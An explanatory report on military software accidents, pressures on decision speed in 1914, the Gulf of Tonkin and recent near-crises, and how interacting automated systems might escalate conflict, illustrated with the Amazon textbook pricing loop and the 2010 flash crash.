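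*Gettysburg* is the case where software clearly mattered. The reported faults prevented Aegis from displaying some IFF replies or matching them to the right tracks. These were data-handling faults, and no account suggests that a trained model misclassified the jets as missiles.

Secrecy prevents a firmer answer. The Navy redacted many of its conclusions about *Gettysburg*, and Iran has not released the evidence behind its account of Flight 752. Either crew could have used an undisclosed AI tool, but *Gettysburg*'s faulty IFF system and the Iranian unit's misaligned radar are enough to explain the misidentifications. Officials have not yet publicly identified the weapon that fired on the F-15Es or explained how its operator chose the target.

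## Does the fault lie with crews, with complex systems or with how the software was made?

Official inquiries into these accidents usually concentrate on the people on duty. The American investigation into the loss of Flight 655 mentioned the captain of USS *Vincennes* more than 70 times in 153 pages but never mentioned RCA, which built the ship's Aegis combat system. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who made this count for *Machine Failing*, argues that the decisions that mattered most came years earlier, when officials and contractors specified the software. One older theory attributes such accidents to the complexity of the equipment, and another to the organisation that uses it.

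### What each theory predicts

In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory, which holds that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them, because they combine complexity with tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw. Under tight coupling, one step follows another so quickly that there is little time to catch an error. A fast process needs central control and fixed rules, but an unexpected fault needs someone on the spot who understands the equipment and is free to act. Organisations find it hard to provide both. If Perrow is right, accidents should begin with surprising combinations of small events.

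Research on high-reliability organisations began in 1984, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. Three Berkeley researchers studied why some organisations, including two US Navy aircraft carriers, did dangerous work with few accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, expected a ship's crew to follow set procedures closely and were surprised by how flexibly it worked. Researchers in this field believe that organisations can prevent serious accidents by training people, deferring to whoever knows most and paying attention to small failures. They would expect accidents where crews are inexperienced or ignore warnings.

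Ding blames the "waterfall" method of making software, in which a contractor specifies, designs, builds and tests a system in that order. Users see the system properly only near the end. By then the displays may be awkward, the designers may have missed dangers that a user would have noticed, and even known faults may cost too much to fix. If he is right, accidents should come from predictable faults in the original design.

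Perrow's claim that accidents are unavoidable leaves more room for prevention than it seems to. Suppose a navy runs 60 ships for 30 years, or 1,800 ship-years, and each ship has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.999¹⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.83,

or 83%. If better training or design makes disasters ten times rarer, it falls to about 16%. A disaster would still happen eventually, but perhaps not before the navy retires the ships.

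### The missing altitude display and Patriot's known faults

Ding studied four American cases: the *Vincennes* and Patriot shootdowns, a collision at sea in 2017, and the airlift from Kabul in 2021. He used process tracing, which involves following the decisions behind an event and checking each one against the predictions of rival theories. His sources included declassified records, an archived forum on computer risks, and interviews with engineers and officials. He deliberately chose accidents that other writers had used to illustrate the two older theories.

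His most striking witness is Matt Jaffe, who had used forerunners of Aegis aboard ships in the Vietnam War and was an engineer at RCA in the mid-1970s. Jaffe wanted the Aegis display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, but his managers refused. He remembers "literally screaming" at his boss. *Vincennes* had no such indicator in 1988, when its crew believed a climbing airliner was diving towards them.

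The managers had some good reasons for leaving out the rate-of-climb indicator. Screen space was limited, more information could overwhelm operators, and the width of the radar beam could make the rate of climb unreliable. The managers also said the Navy had never asked for the indicator. According to Jaffe, the Navy's comments came from senior officers who had no operational experience of such systems and reviewed the written requirements in one meeting of a few hours.

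Jaffe was recalling an argument from almost fifty years earlier in which events had proved him right, so his memory may be selective. But Admiral Crowe independently recommended studying the same kind of indicator after the shootdown. The story also complicates Ding's remedy. RCA had an experienced user on its staff from an early stage, but consulting users achieves little if managers can overrule them.

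Evidence indicates that the Army knew before 2003 that Patriot's IFF was weak and that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but fixed neither fault. Ding traces this to a procurement process in which production went ahead regardless of test results. Congress's auditors had reported in 1983 that the Army thought it necessary to proceed even though tests had identified "major problems". Hawley told Ding that an insect landing on an early Patriot control panel could change its settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

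This evidence doesn't clearly support Ding over the high-reliability researchers. An army that paid attention to small failures would have insisted on a repair, whatever method the contractor used. IFF is also a weak example for a theory about software, because the Tornado's IFF had probably just lost power. The broad criteria for recognising a missile are a better example.

### The collision of USS *John S. McCain*

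On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died in the collision. The crew had only about three minutes to work out what a computerised control system was doing.

Miller, Rose and colleagues reconstructed the accident for the news organisation ProPublica. The ship had a new touch-screen steering and navigation system from Northrop Grumman, meant to let as few as three sailors run the bridge. The system raised 63 alerts that August, mostly about steering, and the captain, Alfredo Sanchez, had stopped trusting it. He put it into a backup mode that gave him more direct control. In that mode, a sailor at either console could take the steering without the confirmation from both consoles that normal mode required.

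1. At about 5:20 a.m., Sanchez orders the helmsman to keep the steering and hand control of the speed to a sailor at the next console.
2. During the handover, somebody transfers the steering as well. Neither sailor notices, because the only sign is a small box of text on each screen.
3. The helmsman turns the wheel, nothing happens, and at 5:20:39 he reports a loss of steering.
4. The handover also unlinks the controls of the two propellers. When an officer orders the ship to slow down, the second sailor unknowingly slows only the left propeller, and the ship swings left.
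5. Sailors at the stern and on the bridge press override buttons, each taking control from the other.
6. At 5:23:58, the tanker hits the destroyer.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found no malfunction. In *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), the board concluded that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which led to weak training and procedures. In its full findings, reproduced by PassageMaker, the board added that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely. It also found that the crew would probably have avoided the collision if someone had pressed the override button at the helm as soon as the steering seemed to fail. Miller and colleagues report that many sailors thought this button sent control to the stern.

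The evidence of poor training is strong. The chief petty officer who trained the sailors had received at most an hour of instruction. The sailor supervising the two consoles had come from a cruiser without the new system and had no formal training on it. Two months earlier, another destroyer of the same fleet, USS *Fitzgerald*, had collided with a merchant ship off Japan, killing seven sailors. *Fitzgerald* did not have the new system, so such an accident could happen without touch screens.

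There is also good evidence against the design. The Navy acknowledged in its own review that the system had "known vulnerabilities" in transferring steering and speed control. According to Ding, the people who modernised it had not consulted the Navy's experts on how sailors use equipment. He also writes that the ship could be steered only by touch screen, but Miller and colleagues describe the helmsman turning a wheel. The ship did lack physical throttles, and the NTSB thought these would have made it easier to notice that the propellers were running at different speeds, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site.

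When the Navy surveyed its crews about the touchscreen controls, they overwhelmingly asked for physical throttles. The Navy could have asked them before it installed the system. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis admitted that the Navy had made the controls "just overly complex", according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019).

### Repairing software during the Kabul airlift

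Ding's fourth case is meant to show the opposite method working. In August 2021, the United States and its allies flew more than 120,000 people out of Kabul. The US Air Force scheduled the flights with a program from Kessel Run, its own software organisation, which works in short cycles and asks users about each version.

The program soon began to fail because there were more flights than it could handle. Within 12 hours, engineers had added computing capacity and fitted more missions into a compact display. They tested the changes on a separate copy while liaison officers asked users what they needed. Kessel Run's head at the time told Ding that such a repair would have been impossible if users had not seen the program until it was finished.

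Kessel Run's leaders had an interest in saying so. The program also did break down, so the case shows that close contact with users can speed up repairs, but not that it prevents faults. The worst result Ding describes is an aircraft leaving without refuelling support and having to land somewhere that would not accept its passengers. A 12-hour repair is fast for a flight schedule, but it would have been too slow to help the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, who had one minute to act.

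### Which faults were foreseeable?

The table compares the main faults in the three accident cases.

| Fault | Did anyone know beforehand? | Would better training have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis did not show whether an aircraft was climbing | Yes, Jaffe had objected in the 1970s | Partly, but operators would still have had to compare numbers during a battle |
| Aegis reused a track number without an alert | Disputed | Probably, if operators had learned to check which aircraft a number referred to |
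| Patriot mistook aircraft for anti-radiation missiles | Yes, from operational tests | Partly, but the crew had a minute and little other information |
| Patriot radars produced false missile tracks | Ding thinks it was hard to foresee | Yes, if the officer had known that readying the launchers would let them fire |
| One console on *McCain* could take the steering unnoticed | Yes, according to the Navy's review | Yes, if the crew had known what the override button did |

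Ding's theory best explains why the equipment had these faults, since somebody knew about at least three of the five. Training better explains the *McCain* collision and the loss of the F/A-18. Crews that understood their systems could probably have prevented both without any change to the software.

Perrow's theory looks weakest in this comparison, but that depends partly on how specifically one describes a fault. In the false alarm at NORAD in November 1979, the last genuine block of data happened to be numbered 001 and the first simulated block 002, according to a military history that Ding cites. Nobody could have predicted that coincidence, but NORAD had foreseen the general danger of running simulations on its live computers.

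Hindsight also makes faults look more obvious than they were. Engineers on a large project raise many objections, and people remember the ones that come before a disaster. Evidence from Congress's auditors avoids this problem, because they finished their interviews about Aegis's testing in March 1988, almost four months before the shootdown. They found that crews in the tests could work out roughly when and from where each threat would come. However, they were criticising the tests, not the missing altitude indicator.

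### What four American cases cannot show

All three accidents Ding studied involved software made by the waterfall method, and the one success did not. This is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because the American military made most of its software that way. If 9 in 10 systems were made by the waterfall method and the method had no effect on safety, there would still be about a 73% chance that three randomly chosen accidents all involved it (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). Showing that the method raises the risk would also require data on waterfall systems that worked safely and user-tested systems that failed.

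Other destroyers had used *McCain*'s steering system, with the same software, since 2011 without a major incident. A bad design can raise the risk for every ship that has it, but it cannot explain why this crew had a collision that night.

Ding thinks his theory applies to other countries, but he studied only American cases because he could get interviews and records for them. Foreign cases might support a different explanation. Simulated data caused a false alarm in the Soviet warning network as well as at NORAD, although the two countries bought their computers in very different ways. This suggests that the danger does not come only from American contracting.

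### Conflicting advice for autonomous weapons

Scharre applies Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons and concludes that testing and training can reduce the risk of an accident but never remove it. Weapons of the same type may also share a fault, so many could attack the wrong targets at once. He therefore recommends keeping a person in the loop wherever possible, to combine the machine's speed with human judgement.

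The high-reliability approach would put more effort into the crew, through long practice and by encouraging juniors to challenge a commander. These habits are hard to keep up. APSF (2003), a patient-safety newsletter, describes how the American submarine USS *Greeneville* hit a Japanese fishing boat partly because sailors did not question their captain. By its account, the crew's culture went from reliable to unreliable within hours. *Organizing for Reliability* also notes that the original research covered only parts of organisations, such as flight operations. A carrier can launch and land its jets safely while its escort shoots one down, as USS *Gettysburg* did in 2024.

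In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticise both older theories, partly for confusing reliability with safety. An automatic gun that always fires at whatever meets its criteria is reliable, but it is unsafe if a friendly aircraft can meet them.

Ding wants operators to help design military AI from the start and developers to revise it often. Frequent revision can conflict with crews' need for long practice on familiar equipment. Northrop Grumman kept improving *McCain*'s steering system, so the controls differed from ship to ship and the manual on board was three years out of date. Frequent changes to a weapon's targeting software would also make earlier tests less informative. A navy could reduce the conflict by letting crews try many versions ashore and then keeping one version at sea. Ding doubts that continuous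 updating suits nuclear command systems.

A similar conflict concerns how much freedom operators should have. High-reliability researchers value experienced people who know when to depart from procedure. But Sanchez's use of backup mode removed a safeguard, and the NTSB told the Navy to reserve that mode for emergencies. The researchers could reply that Sanchez was not an expert on this system and had rejected his officers' advice to put more sailors on watch.

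Safeguards can add the complexity that Perrow warned about. The backup mode on *McCain* let any station take over steering so that sailors could still control the ship if an attack destroyed the bridge. Requiring a second confirmation would have prevented the mistake, but it could have left a damaged ship without steering.

How to balance this advice depends on how much time the crew will have. When a gun has two seconds to stop a missile, even an expert at the console can do little, so safety depends mostly on the design, the testing and the decision to switch on automatic mode. Captain Rogers had nearly four minutes, enough for a better-organised team to check the altitude again.

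## Has a fast or automatic response ever started a war?

None of the accidents described so far started a war, although several happened during one. Two other cases are stronger candidates. In 1914, moving armies by railway timetable may have led to the First World War. In 1964, the United States bombed North Vietnam after a reported night attack on two American destroyers that almost certainly never happened.

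### The railway timetables of July 1914

The armies of continental Europe consisted largely of reservists, civilians with some military training. To mobilise, a country called them up, equipped them and took them to the frontier by train. According to The National Archives' *Timetable to mobilisation*, each man rejoined his unit, the units combined into brigades and armies, and prearranged trains carried them at fixed hours. France had to move nearly 3 million men in 4,278 trains. General staffs spent years on these schedules. They believed that any improvisation could wreck them, and that whoever finished mobilising first might win. According to HistoryNet, Prussia had brought nearly half a million men to the French border in 11 days in 1870.

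Germany was in the greatest hurry because it expected to fight France and Russia together. Its plan was to defeat France first, by way of Belgium, while Russia was still assembling its larger army. Every day that Russia prepared while Germany waited made the plan less likely to work. The plan also required German troops to cross into Belgium and seize the fortress city of Liège within days. German mobilisation therefore meant war, whereas other armies could mobilise and then wait behind their frontiers.

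Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914. Russia, which supported Serbia, ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany mobilised and declared war on Russia on 1 August, and by 4 August France and Britain were also at war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* that a flaw in the mobilisation plans, above all Germany's, made a general war unavoidable once the plans were set in motion. Derrick's *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* quotes Taylor's description of the war as "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables".

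Two rulers did interrupt the process. On the evening of 29 July, the Tsar withdrew an order for general mobilisation just before the telegraph office sent it out, but he approved it again the next afternoon. On 1 August, the Kaiser heard that Britain might keep France out of the war and told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of his general staff, to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that this was impossible. The Kaiser still halted the advance into Luxembourg for several hours, until he learned that the British offer was a misunderstanding. The general in charge of the railways later wrote a book to prove that he could have turned the army round. Ham also judges in *War by train timetable* that stopping the trains would have been difficult but "not technically impossible".

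Moltke's answer was partly a result of his own planning. His staff had kept a second plan, for deploying mainly against Russia, but decided in 1913 to stop updating it. The Kaiser therefore had no worked-out alternative to choose in 1914.

### Did the leaders know what they were doing?

In Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues' *New Light on 1914?* (2017), Marc Trachtenberg, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that political leaders understood the risks of mobilising and accepted them, rather than being overwhelmed by military schedules. On 24 and 25 July 1914, Russian ministers agreed on preparations that would let the army mobilise faster later, and they tried to keep these secret. They could have taken the measures openly if they had thought them harmless. German generals learned of them anyway, and on 28 July Moltke warned that Germany's position was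 getting worse "from day to day".

German leaders also had a reason for war unrelated to trains. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg later admitted that the war was "in a certain sense" preventive, according to notes of a 1918 conversation quoted in Jarausch's *The Illusion of Limited War* (1969). The generals had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated in 1914, but not two years later. Trachtenberg finds similar thinking in Paris, where a senior general wrote on 30 July that France would never have a better strategic opportunity.

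Trachtenberg concedes part of Taylor's case. At 3 a.m. on 30 July, Bethmann Hollweg demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated solution. The next day, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, was ready to promise that Britain would stay out of the war if Germany made a reasonable proposal and France and Russia refused it. By then, Russia had ordered general mobilisation. Trachtenberg calls the argument that this order prevented a settlement "largely correct". The military preparations used up the time for negotiating, but he adds that the governments had become interested in a settlement only because those preparations had convinced them that war was close.

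Dale Copeland, another political scientist in the same exchange, thinks the order of the mobilisations hardly matters. In his view, Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, so more time would not have produced peace. Stephen Schuker, a historian, similarly concludes that Germany's governing elite was the only one that looked for an excuse to strike first.

Taylor's claim is therefore a weak explanation of why Europe went to war, but a stronger one of why the last attempts at mediation failed. Even if Copeland is wrong about Germany, the process was not automatic. It took days, and at every stage a ruler or minister had to sign an order, and at least two of them hesitated to sign.

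### The Gulf of Tonkin, 4 August 1964

On 2 August 1964, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer USS *Maddox*, which was collecting signals intelligence off their coast. American-backed South Vietnamese commandos had shelled nearby islands a few nights earlier. President Lyndon Johnson did not order a reprisal, but he sent *Maddox* back with a second destroyer, USS *Turner Joy*.

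Two nights later, in bad weather and almost total darkness, the ships reported a second attack. Three kinds of evidence seemed to support it.

- *Maddox*'s sonar operator reported more than 20 torpedoes. Officers later noticed that the reports came when the ship turned sharply, and concluded that he had probably heard its own propellers reflected off the rudder. *Turner Joy*'s sonar detected no torpedoes.
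- Radar showed what looked like fast boats, but the contacts appeared and vanished, and weather in the gulf often produced false echoes. James Stockdale, a Navy pilot who flew over the ships during the supposed battle, saw no boats at all.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had warned the ships to expect an attack, and afterwards it produced a North Vietnamese message that seemed to describe the battle.

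NSA historian Robert Hanyok re-examined the intercepts for *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* (2001), which the agency kept secret until 2005. He concluded that no attack took place that night. The warning was based on a misreading of messages about boats damaged on 2 August, and the later message probably described the earlier fight. Hanyok also found that officials had received only a small part of the relevant intercepts, mostly those that appeared to confirm an attack.

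The sonar, radar and intercepts were not independent confirmation, although they appeared to be. The warning had led the crews to expect torpedo boats, so they were more likely to see boats in a doubtful echo. Their reports then made the intercepted message look to officials in Washington like an account of the same battle.

Within hours, Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two ships, cabled that "freak weather effects" on radar and "overeager sonarmen" might account for many of the reports. He suggested a full evaluation before any further action. His message reached Washington at about 1:30 p.m. When his superiors questioned him, he said he was still certain of the original ambush. The Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, treated the intercepted message as proof. At 11:36 p.m., about 14 hours after the first reports of fighting, Johnson announced air strikes on television. American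 aircraft flew 64 sorties against torpedo-boat bases and an oil depot. On 7 August, Congress authorised the president to take "all necessary measures" to repel attacks and prevent further aggression. The House voted 416 to 0 and the Senate 88 to 2.

### An error that suited a policy

Johnson's officials had drafted a congressional resolution on Vietnam months before either incident, and the military had prepared lists of targets in the north. Johnson was also running for election against Barry Goldwater, who accused him of weakness. The plans and the campaign made it easy to accept the evidence of an attack and gave Johnson reason not to wait for daylight, when aircraft could have searched for wreckage.

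Johnson and his officials probably believed the false report of an attack because it fitted both the events of 2 August and the policy they were considering. If Johnson had only wanted a pretext, he could have used the real attack two days earlier. Hanyok blamed the intelligence failure mainly on analysts who would not admit a mistake, rather than on orders from the White House.

The error clearly caused the air strikes of 5 August and the timing of the resolution. The case that it caused the war is much weaker. Johnson did not retaliate when guerrillas attacked an American air base in November. Sustained bombing of the north began only in March 1965, after an attack at Pleiku in February had killed eight Americans. Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, remarked that "Pleikus are streetcars", meaning that another incident would soon have come along. The resolution still mattered,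 because it let Johnson send hundreds of thousands of soldiers without a further vote on whether to go to war.

Officials in Washington had more time to decide than the crew of USS *Vincennes* did. Herrick's doubts reached Washington about ten hours before Johnson spoke. The administration could have delayed the strikes by a day with little military disadvantage, since no second wave of boats was coming.

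### How often fear of an attack starts a war

A country starts a pre-emptive war because it believes the other side is about to attack. This is the kind of war that fast weapons and false alarms should make most likely. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found that three of the 67 interstate wars between 1816 and 1980, or about 4%, were pre-emptive: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He argued that the political costs of striking first usually outweigh the military advantage.

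*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a much higher figure, with a best estimate of 29% of 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars. That count also includes preventive wars, in which a country attacks because it expects to be weaker in future, as Bethmann Hollweg said of Germany. A country with that motive may wait months for a good time to attack, so Reiter's count is the better guide to the effects of speed and sudden fear.

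Even in his three cases, leaders decided slowly. Israel's cabinet argued for about three weeks after Egyptian troops moved into Sinai. China's leaders debated for much of October 1950 before their army crossed into Korea. No commander with only a few minutes to decide started either war.

Reiter's count has two limits. It measures how many wars began by pre-emption, not how often a fear of attack led to war. And many of the 67 wars took place before any country had missiles that could arrive within minutes.

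Lists of interstate wars also leave out fighting between states and peoples they did not recognise as states. In *Do Accidental Wars Happen?* (2021), Andrew Szarejko looks for evidence in the wars between the United States and Native American nations, which gives more reason to take accidental war seriously. A junior officer could start a fight weeks before his government heard of it. In 1854, for example, Lieutenant John Grattan led about 30 men into a Lakota camp in present-day Wyoming to arrest someone over a stray cow. Shooting broke out, and the Lakota killed the whole party. But the Army's response was deliberate, as it sent an expedition the next year that killed more than 80 people in a Lakota village.

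*The problem with accidental war* (Quackenbush, 2023) takes the opposite side, arguing that accidental wars do not happen and that even 1914 began with deliberate choices. It defines an accidental war as one that breaks out although no one has decided to go to war, and its conclusion depends heavily on that definition. Grattan's fight was unplanned, but the expedition was deliberate, so Quackenbush could accept every fact in the story and still deny that the war was an accident. As long as people order every reprisal, he can point to a decision, but a weapon that retaliated by itself could start a war that was accidental by his definition.

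### Iran after Flight 655

The mistaken shootdown of Flight 655 in July 1988 did not start a war, although Iran had strong grounds for retaliation and many Iranians believed that the Americans had shot the airliner down on purpose. Iran was exhausted by eight years of war with Iraq, and the US Navy had sunk or crippled several Iranian ships that April. Iran's government complained to the UN Security Council and, two weeks after the shootdown, accepted a ceasefire with Iraq that it had resisted for a year. Some Iranian leaders seem to have read the loss of the airliner as a sign that the United States would join the war on Iraq's side, so the shootdown may have helped to end that war.

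Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989. In a 1996 settlement, the US government expressed deep regret and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability.

Iran may also have responded to the shootdown with violence. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Investigators at first suspected that Iran had hired a Palestinian group to take revenge, but a Scottish court later convicted a Libyan intelligence officer, and no court has found Iran responsible. If the early suspicion was right, the retaliation came months after the shootdown and in a form that Iran could deny.

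Political relations before an accident also affect how a government interprets it. After Iraq attacked USS *Stark* in 1987, the United States accepted Iraq's apology, and President Reagan blamed Iran for the wider war. The United States wanted to keep Iran from winning, so it had little reason to treat Iraq as an enemy.

### An Indian missile in Pakistan, March 2022

On 9 March 2022, an Indian unit accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile towards Pakistan, which, like India, has nuclear weapons. Pakistan said that its air defence centre detected the missile inside India at 6:43 p.m. and that it crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 6:50 p.m., after flying 124 km through Pakistani airspace. The missile carried no live warhead and killed nobody.

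Pakistan's military announced the incident the next day and complained that India had not called to explain. India admitted the launch on 11 March and blamed a technical malfunction. In August it dismissed three air force officers after an inquiry found they had deviated from standard procedures. Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because something about the launch seemed wrong. Neither government has confirmed this.

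Pakistan's officers had several reasons to doubt that the missile was an attack. India had fired only one, and it hit nothing important. The border had also been fairly quiet since the two armies renewed a ceasefire in 2021. The same launch would have been much more dangerous three years earlier, in February 2019, when the two air forces were bombing each other's territory. An Indian air defence unit was so tense then that it shot down one of India's own helicopters, killing all six people on board.

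### An explosion in Poland, November 2022

On 15 November 2022, Russia fired more than 90 missiles at Ukraine. That afternoon, a missile hit a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village about 6 km from the Ukrainian border, and killed two men. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The Associated Press, citing an American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, but later withdrew the story.

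Poland raised the readiness of some military units and called its allies. NATO aircraft and radars had been watching the area, so the allies could check where the missile came from. Within hours, President Joe Biden said its path made a launch from Russia unlikely. By the next day, Poland's president and NATO's secretary general had said it was probably a Ukrainian air defence missile that had missed its target. Ukraine's president at first insisted it was Russian. Polish investigators later concluded that it was a Ukrainian S-300, a Soviet-designed type that Russia also uses.

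NATO's treaty also helped. It obliges each member to take whatever action it "deems necessary" after an attack, so governments have to confer and agree that an attack has taken place. This requirement gave people a day to examine the wreckage in November 2022, although critics often see it as a weakness.

These peaceful outcomes are only weak evidence that the next accident will end peacefully. Even if the Iranian, Pakistani and Polish cases had each carried a 20% chance of war, the chance of all three ending peacefully would have been about half (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

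### Would there still be time if the reply were automatic?

In all three cases, the government lost little by waiting, because the airliner was already in the sea or the missiles had already landed, no further attack was on its way, and a reprisal would have been as effective a week later. Waiting was different for Germany in 1914, whose generals believed that each day of delay would lose them the war, and it would also be different for a country that relied on launch on warning.

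Automating a defence would not necessarily have removed this time. If a Pakistani battery had automatically shot down the BrahMos, the result would have been wreckage and a diplomatic protest. But a system programmed to retaliate against the launch site of any incoming missile could have fired within the seven minutes before the crash, two days before India explained the launch.

A rule that the system must wait for an explosion, as the Soviet leadership apparently planned to, would have prevented a reprisal in the Pakistani case, because the missile had no live warhead. The rule would not have helped in Poland, where an explosion killed two people and the uncertainty was about who had fired. A program that weighed the evidence might well have attributed the missile to Russia, since it was a type Russia uses and arrived during a Russian barrage. Reaching the correct conclusion took radar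 data from several countries and a willingness to believe that an ally had made a mistake.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, give similar reasons why no Cold War proxy conflict grew into a war between the great powers. They credit direct communication, decision times measured in hours, a shared understanding of which acts risked nuclear war, and the freedom of local forces and their patrons to act separately. They argue that AI could shorten decision times and reduce that freedom. Their assessment is qualitative, and they allow that AI might also help people manage a crisis.

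Slower decisions would not prevent every war. Johnson had ten hours to consider Herrick's doubts, and Europe's governments had more than a month after the assassination that began the 1914 crisis. But holding fire gave Pakistan time to learn that the launch was an accident, and gave Poland time to learn that the missile was Ukrainian.

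## Could two automated forces escalate faster than people can stop them?

Someone had to order each of the reprisals described so far. A flash war is a hypothetical conflict in which automated systems on opposing sides start or widen the fighting without human orders, faster than people can intervene. This could happen even if each system followed its instructions perfectly, because the two sets of instructions could interact in ways that escalate the fighting.

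### From the stock market to the battlefield

Defense One's 2015 essay *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* describes a hypothetical cyber conflict modelled on the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. In the scenario, Country A breaks into Country B's networks to steal information. B's defences automatically trace the intrusion and attack A's computers, and A's defences respond in kind. As the attacks multiply, they cross preset thresholds that trigger retaliation against new networks.

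Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, described a broader version to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025. He expects that over several decades people will more often be unable to react in time, until thousands of drones on each side respond to one another along a whole front while commanders watch like coaches. Competition could push armed forces in this direction even if they would rather keep people in control. Scharre quoted Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States would respond if its rivals' machines made worse but faster decisions.

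The danger would be hard to see in advance. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon have to interact. Two companies could agree to test their programs together, but opposing armed forces keep their software secret, so a crisis might be the first realistic test of how their machines interact.

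### Two booksellers and a $23.6 million textbook

In April 2011, the price of *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on insect genetics, passed $23.6 million on Amazon. According to Defense One, two booksellers were using programs to set their prices. One program always charged 1.27059 times the other seller's price. The other always charged 0.9983 times the first seller's price, which made its copy slightly cheaper. Each time both programs had updated, the price had grown by a factor of

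1.27059 × 0.9983 ≈ 1.268,

or 26.8%. If the book had started at $100, it would have passed $23 million after about 52 rounds.

The price rose even though the second seller undercut its rival every time, because each round multiplied the price by the product of the two sellers' multipliers. Prices grow without limit when that product is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. To stop the rise, the second seller would have needed to charge at most 1 ÷ 1.27059, or about 79%, of the first seller's price. Neither seller could have known whether its own rule was safe without knowing the other's.

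The same arithmetic applies to retaliation. Suppose each side's system answers an attack with one that is a fixed multiple of its size. The table shows how large the attacks become after ten rounds.

| Side A's reply | Side B's reply | Growth per round | Size after ten rounds, if the first attack is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% larger | Equal | 1.10 | 2.6 |
| Equal | Equal | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10% larger | 20% smaller | 0.88 | 0.28 |
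| Equal, but A overestimates each attack by 20% | Equal, but B overestimates each attack by 20% | 1.44 | 38 |

The last row is the most worrying, because both governments could sincerely describe their policy as proportionate. Each side knows its own losses better than the other's, so it is likely to overestimate the relative harm it has suffered. To allow for a 20% overestimate on both sides, each system would have to reply with less than 83% of what it thought it had suffered. But a country that always hits back more weakly may invite further attacks, so its generals would have a reason to reject the safer rule. Even a shrinking exchange can do a lot of harm. With a growth factor of 0.88, one side's attacks would eventually add up to about eight times its first.

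Whether people have time to step in depends on the pace of the rounds, not on the growth factor. The booksellers' 52 rounds would take more than seven weeks at one round a day, which would give either seller time to notice the problem, but less than a minute at one round a second.

Most automatic weapons now in service could not start a loop of automated attacks and counterattacks. Phalanx shoots at incoming missiles, and destroying one does not give the attacker's systems a new attack to respond to. A loop requires weapons that strike the source of an attack, such as a launcher, radar or computer network, so that the other side's system detects the reply as a new attack. The F-16 that fired at a Patriot radar in 2003 struck back in this way, but its pilot chose to fire, and the exchange ended after one shot.

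### Thirteen minutes on 6 May 2010

The flash crash of May 6, 2010 is a well-documented example of trading programs driving one another. The main source is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators of futures and shares. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces its summary. Share prices were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis, and buyers were becoming scarce. The trouble began with the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

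1. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aims to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, probably buy the first contracts. They avoid holding more than a few thousand at a time, so at 2:41 they begin selling.
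3. Their trading raises the total volume, and the fund's program responds by selling faster. The price falls about 3% in four minutes.
4. In 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but end up with only about 200 more than they started with. The price falls another 1.7%.
5. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stops trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumes, the price steadies and then recovers.

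The fund's program sold more when trading volume was high, a more cautious rule than the instruction to sell as fast as possible that Defense One reported. The flaw was that high volume didn't always mean there were plenty of buyers. If high-frequency traders passed 10,000 contracts back and forth among themselves, the program would sell another 900, even though nobody new wanted to buy. In an earlier sale, the same fund had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes for this sale.

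A military system could make the same kind of mistake if it judged danger by the enemy's activity, because its own precautions might cause much of that activity. For example, when one side launches aircraft as a precaution, the other might launch its own in response.

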